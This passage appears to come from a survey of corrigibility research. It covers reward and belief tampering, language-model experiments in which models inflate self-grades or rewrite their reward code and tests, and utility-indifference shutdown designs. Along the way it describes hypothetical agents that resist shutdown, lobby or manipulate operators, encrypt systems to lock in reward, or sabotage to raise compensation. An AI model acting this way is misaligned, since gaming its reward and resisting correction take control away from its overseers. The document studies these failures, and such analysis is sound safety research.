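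Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already proved a general result about agents that can rewrite their own goals in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In one of their examples, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. It then only has to make sure nobody changes the setting back. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The 2016 result is stronger because Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas Everitt and colleagues showed that essentially all optimal policies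 do.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two ways an agent can fail that test. A "hedonistic" agent, such as the chess program, judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but does not foresee that a modification will change its behaviour. It has no incentive to rewrite its goal, but is indifferent to doing so by accident.

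The 2016 theorem covers changes to an agent's goals and policies, and assumes that these changes do not affect its beliefs. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues extend the argument to beliefs. An agent that chooses by its current beliefs about the future gains nothing from giving its later self happier beliefs, so it would turn down the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, in which people could believe that the world was perfect. They remark that an agent would want to tamper with its beliefs only if its designer rewarded predicted "mental states" instead of predicted states of the world. That design led to the edited forecast of 100.

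The same idea removes the agent's reason to tape pictures over the camera. If the reward depends on what the agent now believes about the real diamonds, fake pictures only make it harder for the agent to see.

### What the remedy leaves open

An agent that judges by its present beliefs can still hold false ones. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Designers also have to attach the reward to the right belief. The agent's representation of the world may be unreadable to people, may change as it learns, and may not clearly separate diamonds from pictures of diamonds.

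Another problem arises when a system consists of separate parts. Everitt and colleagues note that planners often find policies that score well in a learned world model but fail in the real environment. The planner and the model together have no incentive to corrupt their beliefs, but a planner rewarded on the model's output treats the model as part of its environment and can score higher by exploiting the model's errors. The same is true of an actor trained on a critic's predictions. Everitt and colleagues think this failure may be less dangerous than other kinds of tampering because it usually leaves the system ineffective.

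The remedy also makes the present reward function very important, and people may want to change it. An agent that foresees the effects of a change will try to prevent it. In a version of the grid world where the expert and the fool both chase the agent to give it feedback, the agent runs from both. If the expert catches it first, it adopts the expert's settings and then runs only from the fool.

Designers could make the agent plan as if its later self would keep pursuing the current goal, whatever happens to the reward function. This is the "ignorant" agent of 2016, and here its ignorance is useful because it gives the agent no reason to resist a change of goal. But the agent also makes no effort to preserve its goal or stay correctable, so it will walk over the tiles if they lie on the shortest path. Everitt and colleagues imagine such an agent with a diamond-making process that nobody can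 stop. Even if it predicts that the user will want no more than a million diamonds, it will start the process, because its current reward function rewards every diamond. The agent also still foresees the work it would lose if pressing the off button halted the machine without changing its reward function.

Two other proposals deal with an agent that can choose its teacher. In one, the reward depends directly on what the user wants, which the agent never observes and has to infer. The agent knows that the fool approves of everything, so it learns nothing by asking him. This requires designers to specify how likely each answer is under each possible wish. If they treat the fool as no less credible than the expert, the agent may average their answers. In the other proposal, the agent uses the feedback it would have received under a policy known to be safe, such as staying in the half of the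 grid where only the expert lives. Its actual choice of teacher then doesn't affect the standard it judges its work by, but it has to predict correctly what would have happened.

### One score or many

Having the agent judge the real outcome by its present forecast stops it from editing its model, but doesn't solve the shutdown problem. Like the outcome maximiser, it still disables the button in the earlier example, because it expects 90 if it does and 50 if it doesn't.

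Suppose instead that the score is a single later forecast, read just after the edit. The agent scores 100, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that. It has no reason to prevent a later shutdown or to finish the project. It may still resist anyone who tries to stop it before the forecast is read. But it no longer needs to disable the button to raise its forecast, since it can make its model predict success with the button in place.

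Now suppose that the agent receives such a score ten times in a row and cares about the total. After the first reading, people will switch it off with probability one half, and a switched-off agent scores 0. Once it has edited its model, its options are worth

$$\text{leave: } 100 + 0.5\cdot 900 = 550, \qquad \text{disable: } 10\cdot 100 = 1{,}000.$$

Repairing the model would also lower the agent's score. If people restored the model after the first reading and its forecast fell back to 50, the agent would score 450 less over the remaining nine readings. It therefore has reason to protect the false forecast and to keep itself running. A myopic agent, which cares only about its next score, would still make the edit but would have no reason to do either of these things.

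This agent will go further than an outcome maximiser to keep itself running. The outcome maximiser stops resisting shutdown once resisting would reduce the value of its task by more than $pV$, where $p$ is the chance of shutdown and $V$ is the value of the task. The self-editing agent can use up the whole project defending itself without lowering its score, because its forecast stays at 100 regardless.

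The agent has to edit itself carefully, because a model that predicts 100 for every action gives it no reason to prefer any action over another, even one that would keep it running. An agent planning ahead would therefore either set up its defences before the edit or falsify only the figure that enters the score and keep the rest of its model accurate.

Ring and Orseau reach a comparable result by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They compare the reinforcement learner with a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its program unchanged. In their test case, the only alternative to the learner's program is a "simpleton" that always sets the delusion box to show zero reward. The learner still receives accurate information alongside its false reward. With full knowledge of the environment, it behaves exactly like the survival agent, because it already has the highest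 possible reward and only a change to its program can take that reward away.

The prediction-seeker also has an incentive to survive, but its position is harder because the box replaces all of its observations. It cannot watch for danger while using the box, and it makes prediction errors when it looks outside. The goal-seeker may first look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it could reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

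Everitt and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the same incentive in an automated system administrator. The program detects that one variable in the computer's memory tracks its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the whole system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again. This behavior requires an agent that understands where its reward comes from and plans to keep it high.

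### Models that grade their own work

Recent experiments with language models test the incentive to inflate a score more directly than they test the incentive to survive. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. In some runs, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In others, it graded itself in response to the same prompt but received the answer's true score as its reward. A third set of runs used the true score and no self-grading. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

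When Llama's grades for its own summaries served as its reward, they rose to about 0.95, while the true score, which measured overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. When Llama was rewarded on the true score and did not grade itself, the true score reached about 0.20. Self-grades that counted as reward exceeded true scores by about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grades did not affect their reward, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap. Models that inflated their grades did not always do the task badly, since Mistral still scored 0.75 on arithmetic.

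Africa and Ting also prove that if an agent can give itself the maximum reward in every state, and honest work earns less, the agent does better by giving itself that reward at every step. Shutdown or repair would remove this option, so an agent with foresight would have an incentive to prevent them. The trained models could learn to give themselves high grades without foresight, because training reinforced high grades. Since a grade is only a number that the model writes down, the experiment does not show whether the models came to believe that their summaries were good.

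*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports a case closer to an edited belief. The measure is a model's certainty about its own output, with no separately stated grade. When training maximised certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then the model collapsed. When certainty served only as a relative weight, training was stable and accuracy ended up higher. Certainty was evidently a useful signal at first but became a poor one when training directly pushed the model to raise it.

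Other experiments let a model tamper with the program that scores it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so in under 1 per cent of cases, but neither retraining against gaming nor training for harmlessness eliminated the behaviour. The review calls the finding striking but cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

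In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model in training can rewrite the tests that determine its reward, and it learns to replace real checks with print statements that always pass. The set-up is deliberately artificial, and the paper acknowledges that blocking write access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening in the model's internal workings. Designers cannot block an agent's access to a forecast it produces itself, unless they take the forecast from a copy of the model that the agent cannot reach or finalize the score before the agent's action can change anything.

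## Compensation for shutdown set by a conditional expectation

Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward for shutting down with one set by a forecast. When someone orders a shutdown, the agent receives the reward it would have expected if nobody had. The agent receives this reward only after the order but plans for it in advance, so the forecast affects its behavior from the start.

### Armstrong's detonator

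The idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). According to an article of the same title in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia, it was the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility.

Armstrong imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the slightest hint that it is turning against people. An AI that foresaw this would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to try, since a plan that ignores the explosives is simpler and less likely to fail. But nobody can set that value by hand. The AI's utility function may be too complicated for its makers to tell what defection is worth to it, and if they could tell, they would do better to make defection worthless.

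Armstrong's solution is to correct the utility function without understanding it. He makes the explosives depend on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, which sets them off with very high probability. He then groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Within a group, let $U(E_1)$ be the utility the AI expects if the explosives go off and $U(E_0)$ the utility it expects if they do not. In every world where they go off, the original utility $u$ becomes

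$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

If the AI expects 5 if there is an explosion and 80 otherwise, the correction takes away 5 and adds 80, so it expects 80 either way. Its makers don't need to know either number. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the event no longer depend on how likely the explosion is.

He prefers a quantum measurement to a less controlled event partly because its probability stays constant. He also worries that an AI might work out in advance that the explosives cannot fail. The correction would then require an expected utility conditional on an impossible event, which means dividing zero by zero. A self-improving AI might also rewrite its utility function to value defection more in worlds where the random event never happens.

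### The 2015 utility function

Soares and colleagues put the idea into a model with two actions. The agent takes a first action $a_1$. Its programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation $o$, which includes the state of the button. Finally the agent takes a second action $a_2$. The programmers have written a utility function $U_N$ for normal work and another, $U_S$, that rewards a proper shutdown. The agent maximises a combination of the two:

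$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if the button stays unpressed,}\\[2pt] U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if someone presses it.}\end{cases}$$

The compensation term $f$ is the difference between two forecasts, both of which depend on the first action:

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid \text{unpressed};\,a_1]-E[U_S\mid \text{pressed};\,a_1].$$

The first forecast is a bonus that compensates the agent for the normal work it loses, which removes its reason to prevent a button press. The second is a penalty that cancels whatever the agent expects to gain from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. Both adjust as the agent's prospects change, so the balance holds even if, for example, the agent wins a lottery.

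Because $f$ depends only on the agent's first action, it adds the same amount to every option for the second. After a press, the agent therefore chooses its second action using $U_S$ alone, so it shuts down. This also keeps the definition from being circular. Forecasting $U_S$ after a press requires knowing what the agent will do then, but that choice doesn't depend on $f$, even though $U$ contains it.

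To find what the agent maximises when it chooses its first action, let $q$ be the chance of a press after $a_1$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
E[U;a_1] &= (1-q)\,E[U_N\mid\text{unpressed};a_1] + q\,\big(E[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1]+f(a_1)\big)\\
&= (1-q)\,E[U_N\mid\text{unpressed};a_1] + q\,\big(E[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1]\\
&\qquad + E[U_N\mid\text{unpressed};a_1]-E[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1]\big)\\
&= (1-q)\,E[U_N\mid\text{unpressed};a_1] + q\,E[U_N\mid\text{unpressed};a_1]\\
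&= E[U_N\mid\text{unpressed};a_1].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line averages over the two states of the button, and the second expands $f$. The two forecasts of $U_S$ then cancel, leaving the same quantity in both cases, so $q$ drops out. The agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as a normal agent would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

So the agent with the task worth 100 no longer disables the button, and it will not give up any normal utility just to change the probability of a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief", meaning that an agent behaves as if some event could never happen.

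### Managing the news

The probability $q$ dropped out of the derivation, but the agent can still influence under what circumstances the button is pressed, and the forecast of normal utility is conditional on no press. Suppose the agent is about to run a project that pays 100 or 0 with equal chance, and shutdown itself is worth 0. People occasionally press the button for reasons unrelated to the project. The agent can spend 10 to build a device that presses the button whenever the project fails.

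Without the device, an unpressed button gives no information about the project, so the agent's score is 50. With the device, the button can stay unpressed only if the project has succeeded. The forecast conditional on an unpressed button is therefore $100-10=90$, and the agent receives this amount whether the project succeeds or fails.

| | Project succeeds | Project fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
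| No device: value of the project | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Device: value of the project less the cost | 90 | −10 | 40 |
| Device: the agent's score | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The agent builds the device. This raises the score by 40, even though the project is no more likely to succeed and is worth 10 less. The law of iterated expectations still holds, since the average of 90 and −10 is 40. But the score uses 90 in both cases, replacing the −10 with a second 90.

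This is managing the news. In the original version by Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent raises its score from 5 to 10 by building a tiny arm that presses the button on tails. The arm is harmless, but the incentive to build such a device grows as the odds of success get worse. In the project example, the agent gains by building the device whenever the chance of success is below 90 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the device raises the score from 1 to 90, so the agent prefers this project with the device to a different project that is certain to score 80.

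An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button could still get other people to press it. It might commit to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that its operators shut it down. The agent would lose nothing from the destruction as long as they reliably did so, because the forecast leaves out every world where someone presses the button.

Good news gives the agent the opposite incentive. Suppose the operators now think the project is dangerous and will press the button if it succeeds. The button then stays unpressed only if the project fails, so the agent's score is 0. If the agent can change their minds by giving up 10, its score rises to 40. Soares and colleagues regard this as potentially disastrous, because $U_N$ is only the programmers' first attempt at a goal, and an outcome that scores highly on it may be the one people need to stop.

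The same trick works on some related designs. Arbital discusses an agent that weights normal utility at 75 per cent and shutdown utility at 25 per cent, whatever the actual chance that the button is pressed. In its example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, so the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The Earth is then safe whenever the button is not pressed, and the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25 per cent. It could "improve" a lottery ticket in the same way, by arranging for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses.

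Soares and colleagues compare managing the news to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Someone who followed it crudely might avoid the doctor because people who see doctors tend to be ill, even though staying at home would not make them healthier. Similarly, the agent with the device makes an unpressed button a sign of success and then acts as if the sign caused it.

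Unlike the patient, who gains nothing by staying at home, the agent does receive a score of 90. An agent that judged its actions only by their effects would also build the device if it had this utility function, so a better decision theory would not be enough. The objective has to change, and Soares and colleagues suggest replacing its conditional expectations with counterfactual ones, which the do() operator can express.

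Armstrong's 2010 version was less exposed to this problem because it used a quantum measurement, and an agent cannot make that measurement depend on how its project turned out. A person, however, can decide whether to press a shutdown button after seeing the results, which is why people want one.

### An agent that does not prepare for shutdown

The forecast of $U_S$ cancels in the derivation, so before the button is pressed the agent ignores how well a shutdown would go. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with an AI that coordinates drones around the world. The designers want the AI to land the drones safely before it switches off, so they give a careful shutdown a higher utility than one that lets the drones fall out of the sky.

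Suppose that a careful shutdown is worth 0 and a crash is worth −1,000. The AI's normal work is worth 100, and fitting the drones with the equipment for a safe landing would take 1 from that. With the equipment, the forecast of normal utility is 99, the compensation is 99, and the score is 99 with or without a press. Without it, the forecast of normal utility is 100 and the compensation is

$$f = 100-(-1{,}000) = 1{,}100,$$

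so the score after a press is $-1{,}000+1{,}100=100$. The AI leaves the equipment out, because the compensation covers the whole cost of the crash. After a press it would gladly land the drones, since $U_S$ then decides what it does, but it no longer has the means.

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept any loss in shutdown utility, however large, for any gain in normal utility, however small. They describe an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If software that stops on command takes slightly longer to write, the agent will write software that doesn't. It will make the same choice when building successors or modifying its own program. Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, with the argument that a self-modifying AI would not keep its shutdown function, because removing it would make shutdown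 disastrous and so raise the compensation. Treating the compensation as a fixed number would avoid this, but then the AI would disapprove of later versions of itself that used a different number.

This failure looks harder to repair than managing the news. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to work exactly like a normal agent until someone presses the button, and a normal agent would not prepare for a shutdown it thought would never come. An agent that prepares must depart somewhat from normal work, and they leave open how much time and effort it should spend. They reject "as much as it takes" because such an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

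### What the human knows and whether the switch works

Even perfect indifference to the button may not keep people in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that an indifferent agent has no incentive to ensure that the human gives the right instruction, or to preserve equipment that it would use only during shutdown. For instance, it may not warn people about a danger that doesn't affect its normal work, because a warning would take time.

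Shutdown instructability is a stricter standard with three parts. When told to shut down, the agent must fully shut down itself and any other agents it has created. It must also ensure that the human is "vigilant", meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse, given the available information. Finally, shutting the agent down must never leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline, because otherwise the agent could stay switched on by making itself indispensable.

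Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference meets a weaker version of the standard, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually arise, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Any first action that is best for normal work must also leave the human vigilant and the agent able to obey. Whatever the agent does, there must be some chance that the human gives each of the two instructions, and shutdown must always be harmless. The designers would have wanted the objective itself to bring about most of these conditions.

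In one counterexample, an AI can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request shutdown. The operator wants shutdown half of the time and, if not manipulated, always requests it in those cases. Manipulation gives the AI a little extra reward and sometimes stops the operator from asking. The indifferent AI manipulates, then obeys whatever instruction it receives. When the operator wants shutdown but doesn't ask for it, the result is worth −4 to the operator, and the policy as a whole averages −¼, which is worse than shutting down. The AI manipulates for the extra reward, not to change the instruction, but corrupting the instruction is a side effect that does not reduce its reward.

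Compensation can also fail because of the point from which the agent's expected reward is calculated. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the reward it would expect once it has reached a situation where someone can press the button. This need not remove the incentive to avoid such situations, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. In one of Carey's cases, the agent submits to shutdown, but only because avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off.

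### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested compensation terms on a simulated agent that runs a car factory and can lobby the people who hold the button. The factory runs for 25 time steps. In each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, do nothing, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent does not lobby, the people decide against petrol cars and press the button at the end of step 6.

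The agent does not have to learn anything, because it predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of the simulator. It discounts future reward by 10 per cent per step. Its lobbying power is how many steps one lobbying action moves the press.

Holtman prints the agent's behaviour as a string of symbols. In the table below, `p` is a step spent making petrol cars, `e` is a step spent making electric cars, `>` is a step spent lobbying to delay the button press, and `#` is the button press.

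| Lobbying power | No compensation | Holtman's compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | `ppppp>p#eeee…` | `pppppp#eeee…` |
| 2 | `ppppp>p>p>p>…` | `pppppp#eeee…` |
| 5 | `ppppp>pppp>pppp…` | `pppppp#eeee…` |

The agent without compensation obeys the button but lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect. At a lobbying power of 2 or 5, it delays the button press for the life of the factory. Raising the post-press reward for an electric car from 1 to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. If people waited to choose this reward until they pressed the button, the agent would lobby them about the reward.

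Holtman instead has the agent compute a balancing term at the moment of the press. If $x$ is the state of the factory at that moment, the term is

$$f_c(x)=V_N(x)-V_S(x),$$

where $V_N(x)$ is what an agent with the normal reward function would go on to earn from that state, and $V_S(x)$ is what an agent with the post-press reward function would earn. With 19 steps left, ten petrol cars a step at the old value of 2 are worth about 173 after discounting, and ten electric cars a step are worth about 86. The agent receives the difference of about 86 on top of its earnings from electric cars, so a press leaves it exactly as well off as no press. With this term, the agent did not lobby at any of the powers Holtman compared.

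Holtman also simulated the 2015 term, which goes back to the step before the press and assumes that the button stays unpressed. It failed to stop the lobbying. The all-knowing agent was certain that the press would come, so the forecast was conditional on an event with zero probability, as Armstrong had feared. Holtman set such undefined values to zero, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, so this result is weak evidence of how the term would work for an agent with some doubt. When he removed the condition but still went back one step, a strong lobbyist asked for an *earlier* press. The term revalued the nine petrol cars from the last lobbying step, which were worth 2 each by the old standard and −2 by the new. This added a spurious bonus of 36, which the agent wanted to collect soon.

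A further simulation reproduced managing the news. The agent could gamble a step's production on making 20 cars or none, and a small arm would press the button if it lost. Holtman tried chances of winning from 30 to 70 per cent. Without compensation, the agent gambled only at 70 per cent, because losing would also end petrol production. With the 2015 term, it gambled even at 30 per cent. With Holtman's term, it refused at 30 and 40 per cent, was indifferent at 50 and gambled above that. The agent with Holtman's term therefore judged the gamble on its real odds but ignored the arm, so it would accept a good bet even with the arm attached.

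### What the balancing term needs

Holtman's term does not make the agent prepare for shutdown. In one simulation, the factory would lose its ability to make electric cars at step 10, and the agent could prevent this by making one fewer car at step 3. It did not, so it built electric cars for three steps after the button press and then stood idle. In another simulation, the agent invested in a better petrol car production line just before the button press and never used it.

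To correct this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward function whenever an agent with the post-press reward function could expect to earn less than 5. The agent then protects electric production and chooses a second assembly line that it can stop over one that it cannot. But the penalty covers only what the post-press reward measures, which is finished cars, so the agent has no reason to make sure that it can stop a sub-agent that builds petrol engines. Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of the balancing term, so that it would care a little about what happens after the press. That agent built the line it could stop, but it also began to lobby again.

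A small side benefit can sway an agent that is indifferent to shutdown. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so also raised that step's car production by 1 per cent, and did neither when it lowered production by 1 per cent. Holtman's guarantee therefore depends on a button that takes real resources to tamper with. He suggests an operations centre that keeps sending cryptographically signed permission to continue, with the button treated as pressed if the permission stops arriving. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the signature or attack the centre.

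Holtman's proof makes three more assumptions. The first is that at least one of the agent's best options always leaves its reward function intact. This fails if someone can offer the agent a large enough bribe to change it. In the simulation, the agent gave up its balancing term for six petrol cars, then went back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the bribe had to be about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too high a penalty would make the agent build elaborate defences against remote dangers, and would let anyone extort cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function.

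The other two assumptions are that the value of a reward does not depend on which reward function the agent contains, and that nothing in the world reacts to the difference. If something can react, the agent can manipulate its own compensation. The balancing term subtracts what an agent with only the post-press reward function would earn. The real agent can build a machine that detects such an agent and sabotages its electric cars. The machine never activates, because the real agent contains the combined reward function, but it lowers the forecast of the hypothetical agent's earnings and so raises the real agent's compensation. In the simulation, the agent built the machine and then lobbied for an earlier press to get the compensation sooner.

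Holtman's improved version computes both forecasts for agents that physically contain the same reward function as the real one, so the machine has nothing to detect. This removes the last two assumptions but not the first. It also does not stop an agent from influencing people for reasons unrelated to the button press, as the AI in Carey and Everitt's counterexample does. Holtman mentions his later paper, in which an agent that provably meets all the formal requirements still does some "lobbying for other reasons".

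## Compensation set by causal or up-to-date forecasts

The 2015 compensation term rewards the device because the term's forecast leaves out every case in which the device presses the button. A designer can restore those cases in two ways. One is to compute the forecast as if something outside the world held the button up, so that the device runs but achieves nothing. The other is to calculate the compensation when the button is pressed, so that it includes whatever has gone wrong by then. A simpler idea is to keep the conditional forecasts and change only their weights.

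### Fixed weights and stable actions

An ordinary agent cares about the chance of a press because that chance decides how much each of its two utility functions counts. The agent with fixed weights in Arbital instead maximises

$$0.75\,E[U_N\mid\text{unpressed};a]+0.25\,E[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

Fixed weights remove one bad motive for wanting the button pressed. Suppose an asteroid threatens the Earth and the damage would lower only the agent's normal utility. An agent with ordinary weights might want a press, because the asteroid would then stop mattering to it. With fixed weights, the asteroid matters just as much however likely a press becomes.

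But the agent's score still depends on what coincides with a button press, so the agent still manages the news. If shutdown is worth 0, building the device that presses the button when the project fails raises the score from $0.75\cdot 50=37.5$ to $0.75\cdot 90=67.5$.

The weights are also arbitrary. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which Jessica Taylor wrote up from an idea of Chris Olah's, instead uses the real chance of a press. The agent looks for a stable action. An action is stable if it is best when the agent treats some probability of a press as fixed, and if taking it leads to that same probability.

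With conditional forecasts, there may be no such action. Suppose the asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting. If the agent takes the chance of a press to be 1 per cent, it commits to pressing the button if the asteroid strikes, because that makes a strike seem only 1 per cent likely. But this commitment makes a press 99 per cent likely. If the agent then takes the chance of a press to be fixed at 99 per cent, it prefers to press the button if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1 per cent likely and restarts the cycle. The agent can end the cycle by choosing between the two commitments with a fair coin toss, since a press is then 50 per cent likely and both look equally good, but it is still trying to use the button to deflect the asteroid.

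Olah and Taylor's actual rule therefore uses the do() operator. Forecasting under do(unpressed) means treating the button as set from outside, regardless of what would normally have caused a press. The asteroid is then just as likely to strike however the button is set, so neither commitment helps.

Taylor tests the rule on an agent with four options:

| Action | Does a press follow? | Value if unpressed | Value if pressed |
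|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and the agent would then rather have made 10 paperclips. If it makes the paperclips, somebody presses the button, and it would rather have shut down. The only stable choice is to toss a coin between these two actions. The chance of a press is then even, so each action seems worth 5, more than the 4.5 for destroying the button or the 2.5 for pressing it.

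The agent leaves the button alone, as intended. But it shuts down only when nobody will press the button, and makes paperclips only when somebody will. Both outcomes are worth 0 in the table, so the agent never gets the 5 it expects, because it ignored a real connection between its action and the press.

A longer game has the same defect. The agent has ten steps, and a person presses the button once it has made eight paperclips. Each step spent making a paperclip scores 1 if the button is never pressed, and each step spent switched off scores 1 if it is. In one stable policy, the agent stops after either seven or eight paperclips, with equal chance. In another, it makes either seven or ten, with equal chance, so it sometimes continues after the button is pressed. Because the chance of a press is one half, a step has an expected score of one half whether the agent makes a paperclip or is switched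 off, so it has no reason to stop when the button is pressed. Taylor looked for a rule that would make the agent stop, but found none that the agent would have an incentive to keep.

A comment on the post points out that this approach doesn't produce the agent people would like, one that notices signs of a coming shutdown and limits the damage but does not try to influence the button press. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a simpler calculation that also makes the press artificially independent of the action, but it still needs an assumed distribution over actions to determine how likely a press is.

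### An intervention on one branch, or on both

Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper, suggested a different use of do() in an online discussion of it. His objective adds to each branch a forecast of what the other would have been worth:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N+E[U_S\mid \text{do(pressed)}] & \text{if the button stays unpressed,}\\[2pt] U_S+E[U_N\mid \text{do(unpressed)}] & \text{if someone presses it.}\end{cases}$$

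Soares thought this met all the paper's requirements but expected it to have a hidden flaw, and the device exposes one. Under do(unpressed), the device cannot inflate the forecast of normal utility, which is $50-10=40$. But the agent receives that forecast only when the project has failed. When the project succeeds, nobody presses the button and the agent keeps the real value of 90. Its average score is $(90+40)/2=65$, which is less than the 90 it got from the 2015 term but more than the 50 it gets without the device.

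The forecast in this objective comes from the agent's model before the observation, so it doesn't account for the failure. The agent has therefore replaced a known loss of 10 with an average calculated without that knowledge.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the agent would also accept bets it is certain to lose. Suppose people are certain to press the button, and someone offers the agent a deal that costs 1 now and pays 2 if the button's signal reads "unpressed". The agent will lose 1, but it accepts because its forecast assumes the signal will read "unpressed" and so predicts a gain of 1. Soares agreed that people could exploit this. He added that the agent would refuse a deal that paid only if people didn't physically press the button, because the intervention changes only the signal and the agent still expects them to press.

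Taylor's version, in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, removes realised outcomes from the ordinary case altogether. She imagines a hidden die that very rarely activates a mechanism in the button. One result jams the button so that nobody can press it, another presses it automatically, and in nearly every case neither happens. The agent scores normal utility if the button jams, shutdown utility if it presses itself, and nothing otherwise. If each mechanism has a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ of activating and $q$ is the weight on normal work, the agent maximises

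$$\varepsilon\big(q\,E[U_N\mid\text{do(unpressed)}]+(1-q)\,E[U_S\mid\text{do(pressed)}]\big).$$

Physical force on the button makes no difference in the cases that count, so the agent has no reason to apply or prevent it. The device is also no longer attractive to the agent, because if the button jams, the device pushes without effect and the project is worth 40 on average instead of 50.

Unlike the 2015 agent, this agent prepares for shutdown. Until the button's state is settled, it tries to serve both utility functions, gathers resources and puts off important decisions. In the drone example, landing equipment lowers utility in normal operation by 1 but prevents a crash with utility −1,000 if the drone is shut down. With equal weights and without the factor $\varepsilon$, fitting the equipment scores $0.5\cdot 99+0.5\cdot 0=49.5$ and leaving it out scores $0.5\cdot 100-0.5\cdot 1{,}000=-450$.

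Taylor still concludes that the design fails. One reason, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that people who press a jammed button may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent optimises for exactly those cases, so it has an incentive to prevent the resistance, perhaps by manipulating people. Suppose that a task is worth 100, that people will want to stop it with probability one half, and that disarming them beforehand reduces that value by 10. Disarming them is then worth 90 and leaving them alone is worth 50. The same calculation led the simple outcome maximiser to disable its button. The do() operator separates the button from people's intentions, but those intentions still have other effects. Designers could tell people to give up if the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic.

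### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, give the two forecasts to separate subagents. One maximises normal utility and reasons as if something will set the button to unpressed. The other maximises shutdown utility and reasons as if something will set it to pressed. If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead.

The first subagent is certain that the button will not be pressed, and the second is certain that it will. Before any press, they agree that the second will control everything if the button is pressed and the first will control everything if it is not. Each believes that it has given up nothing. Once the button's state is known, the right subagent has full control.

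The vetoes protect shutdown in the meantime, because neither subagent will accept a first action that is worse for it than the default. If the first subagent proposes building a child agent that pursues only normal utility and would resist shutdown, the second will usually block it. To handle a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell add one subagent for each moment when the first press could come.

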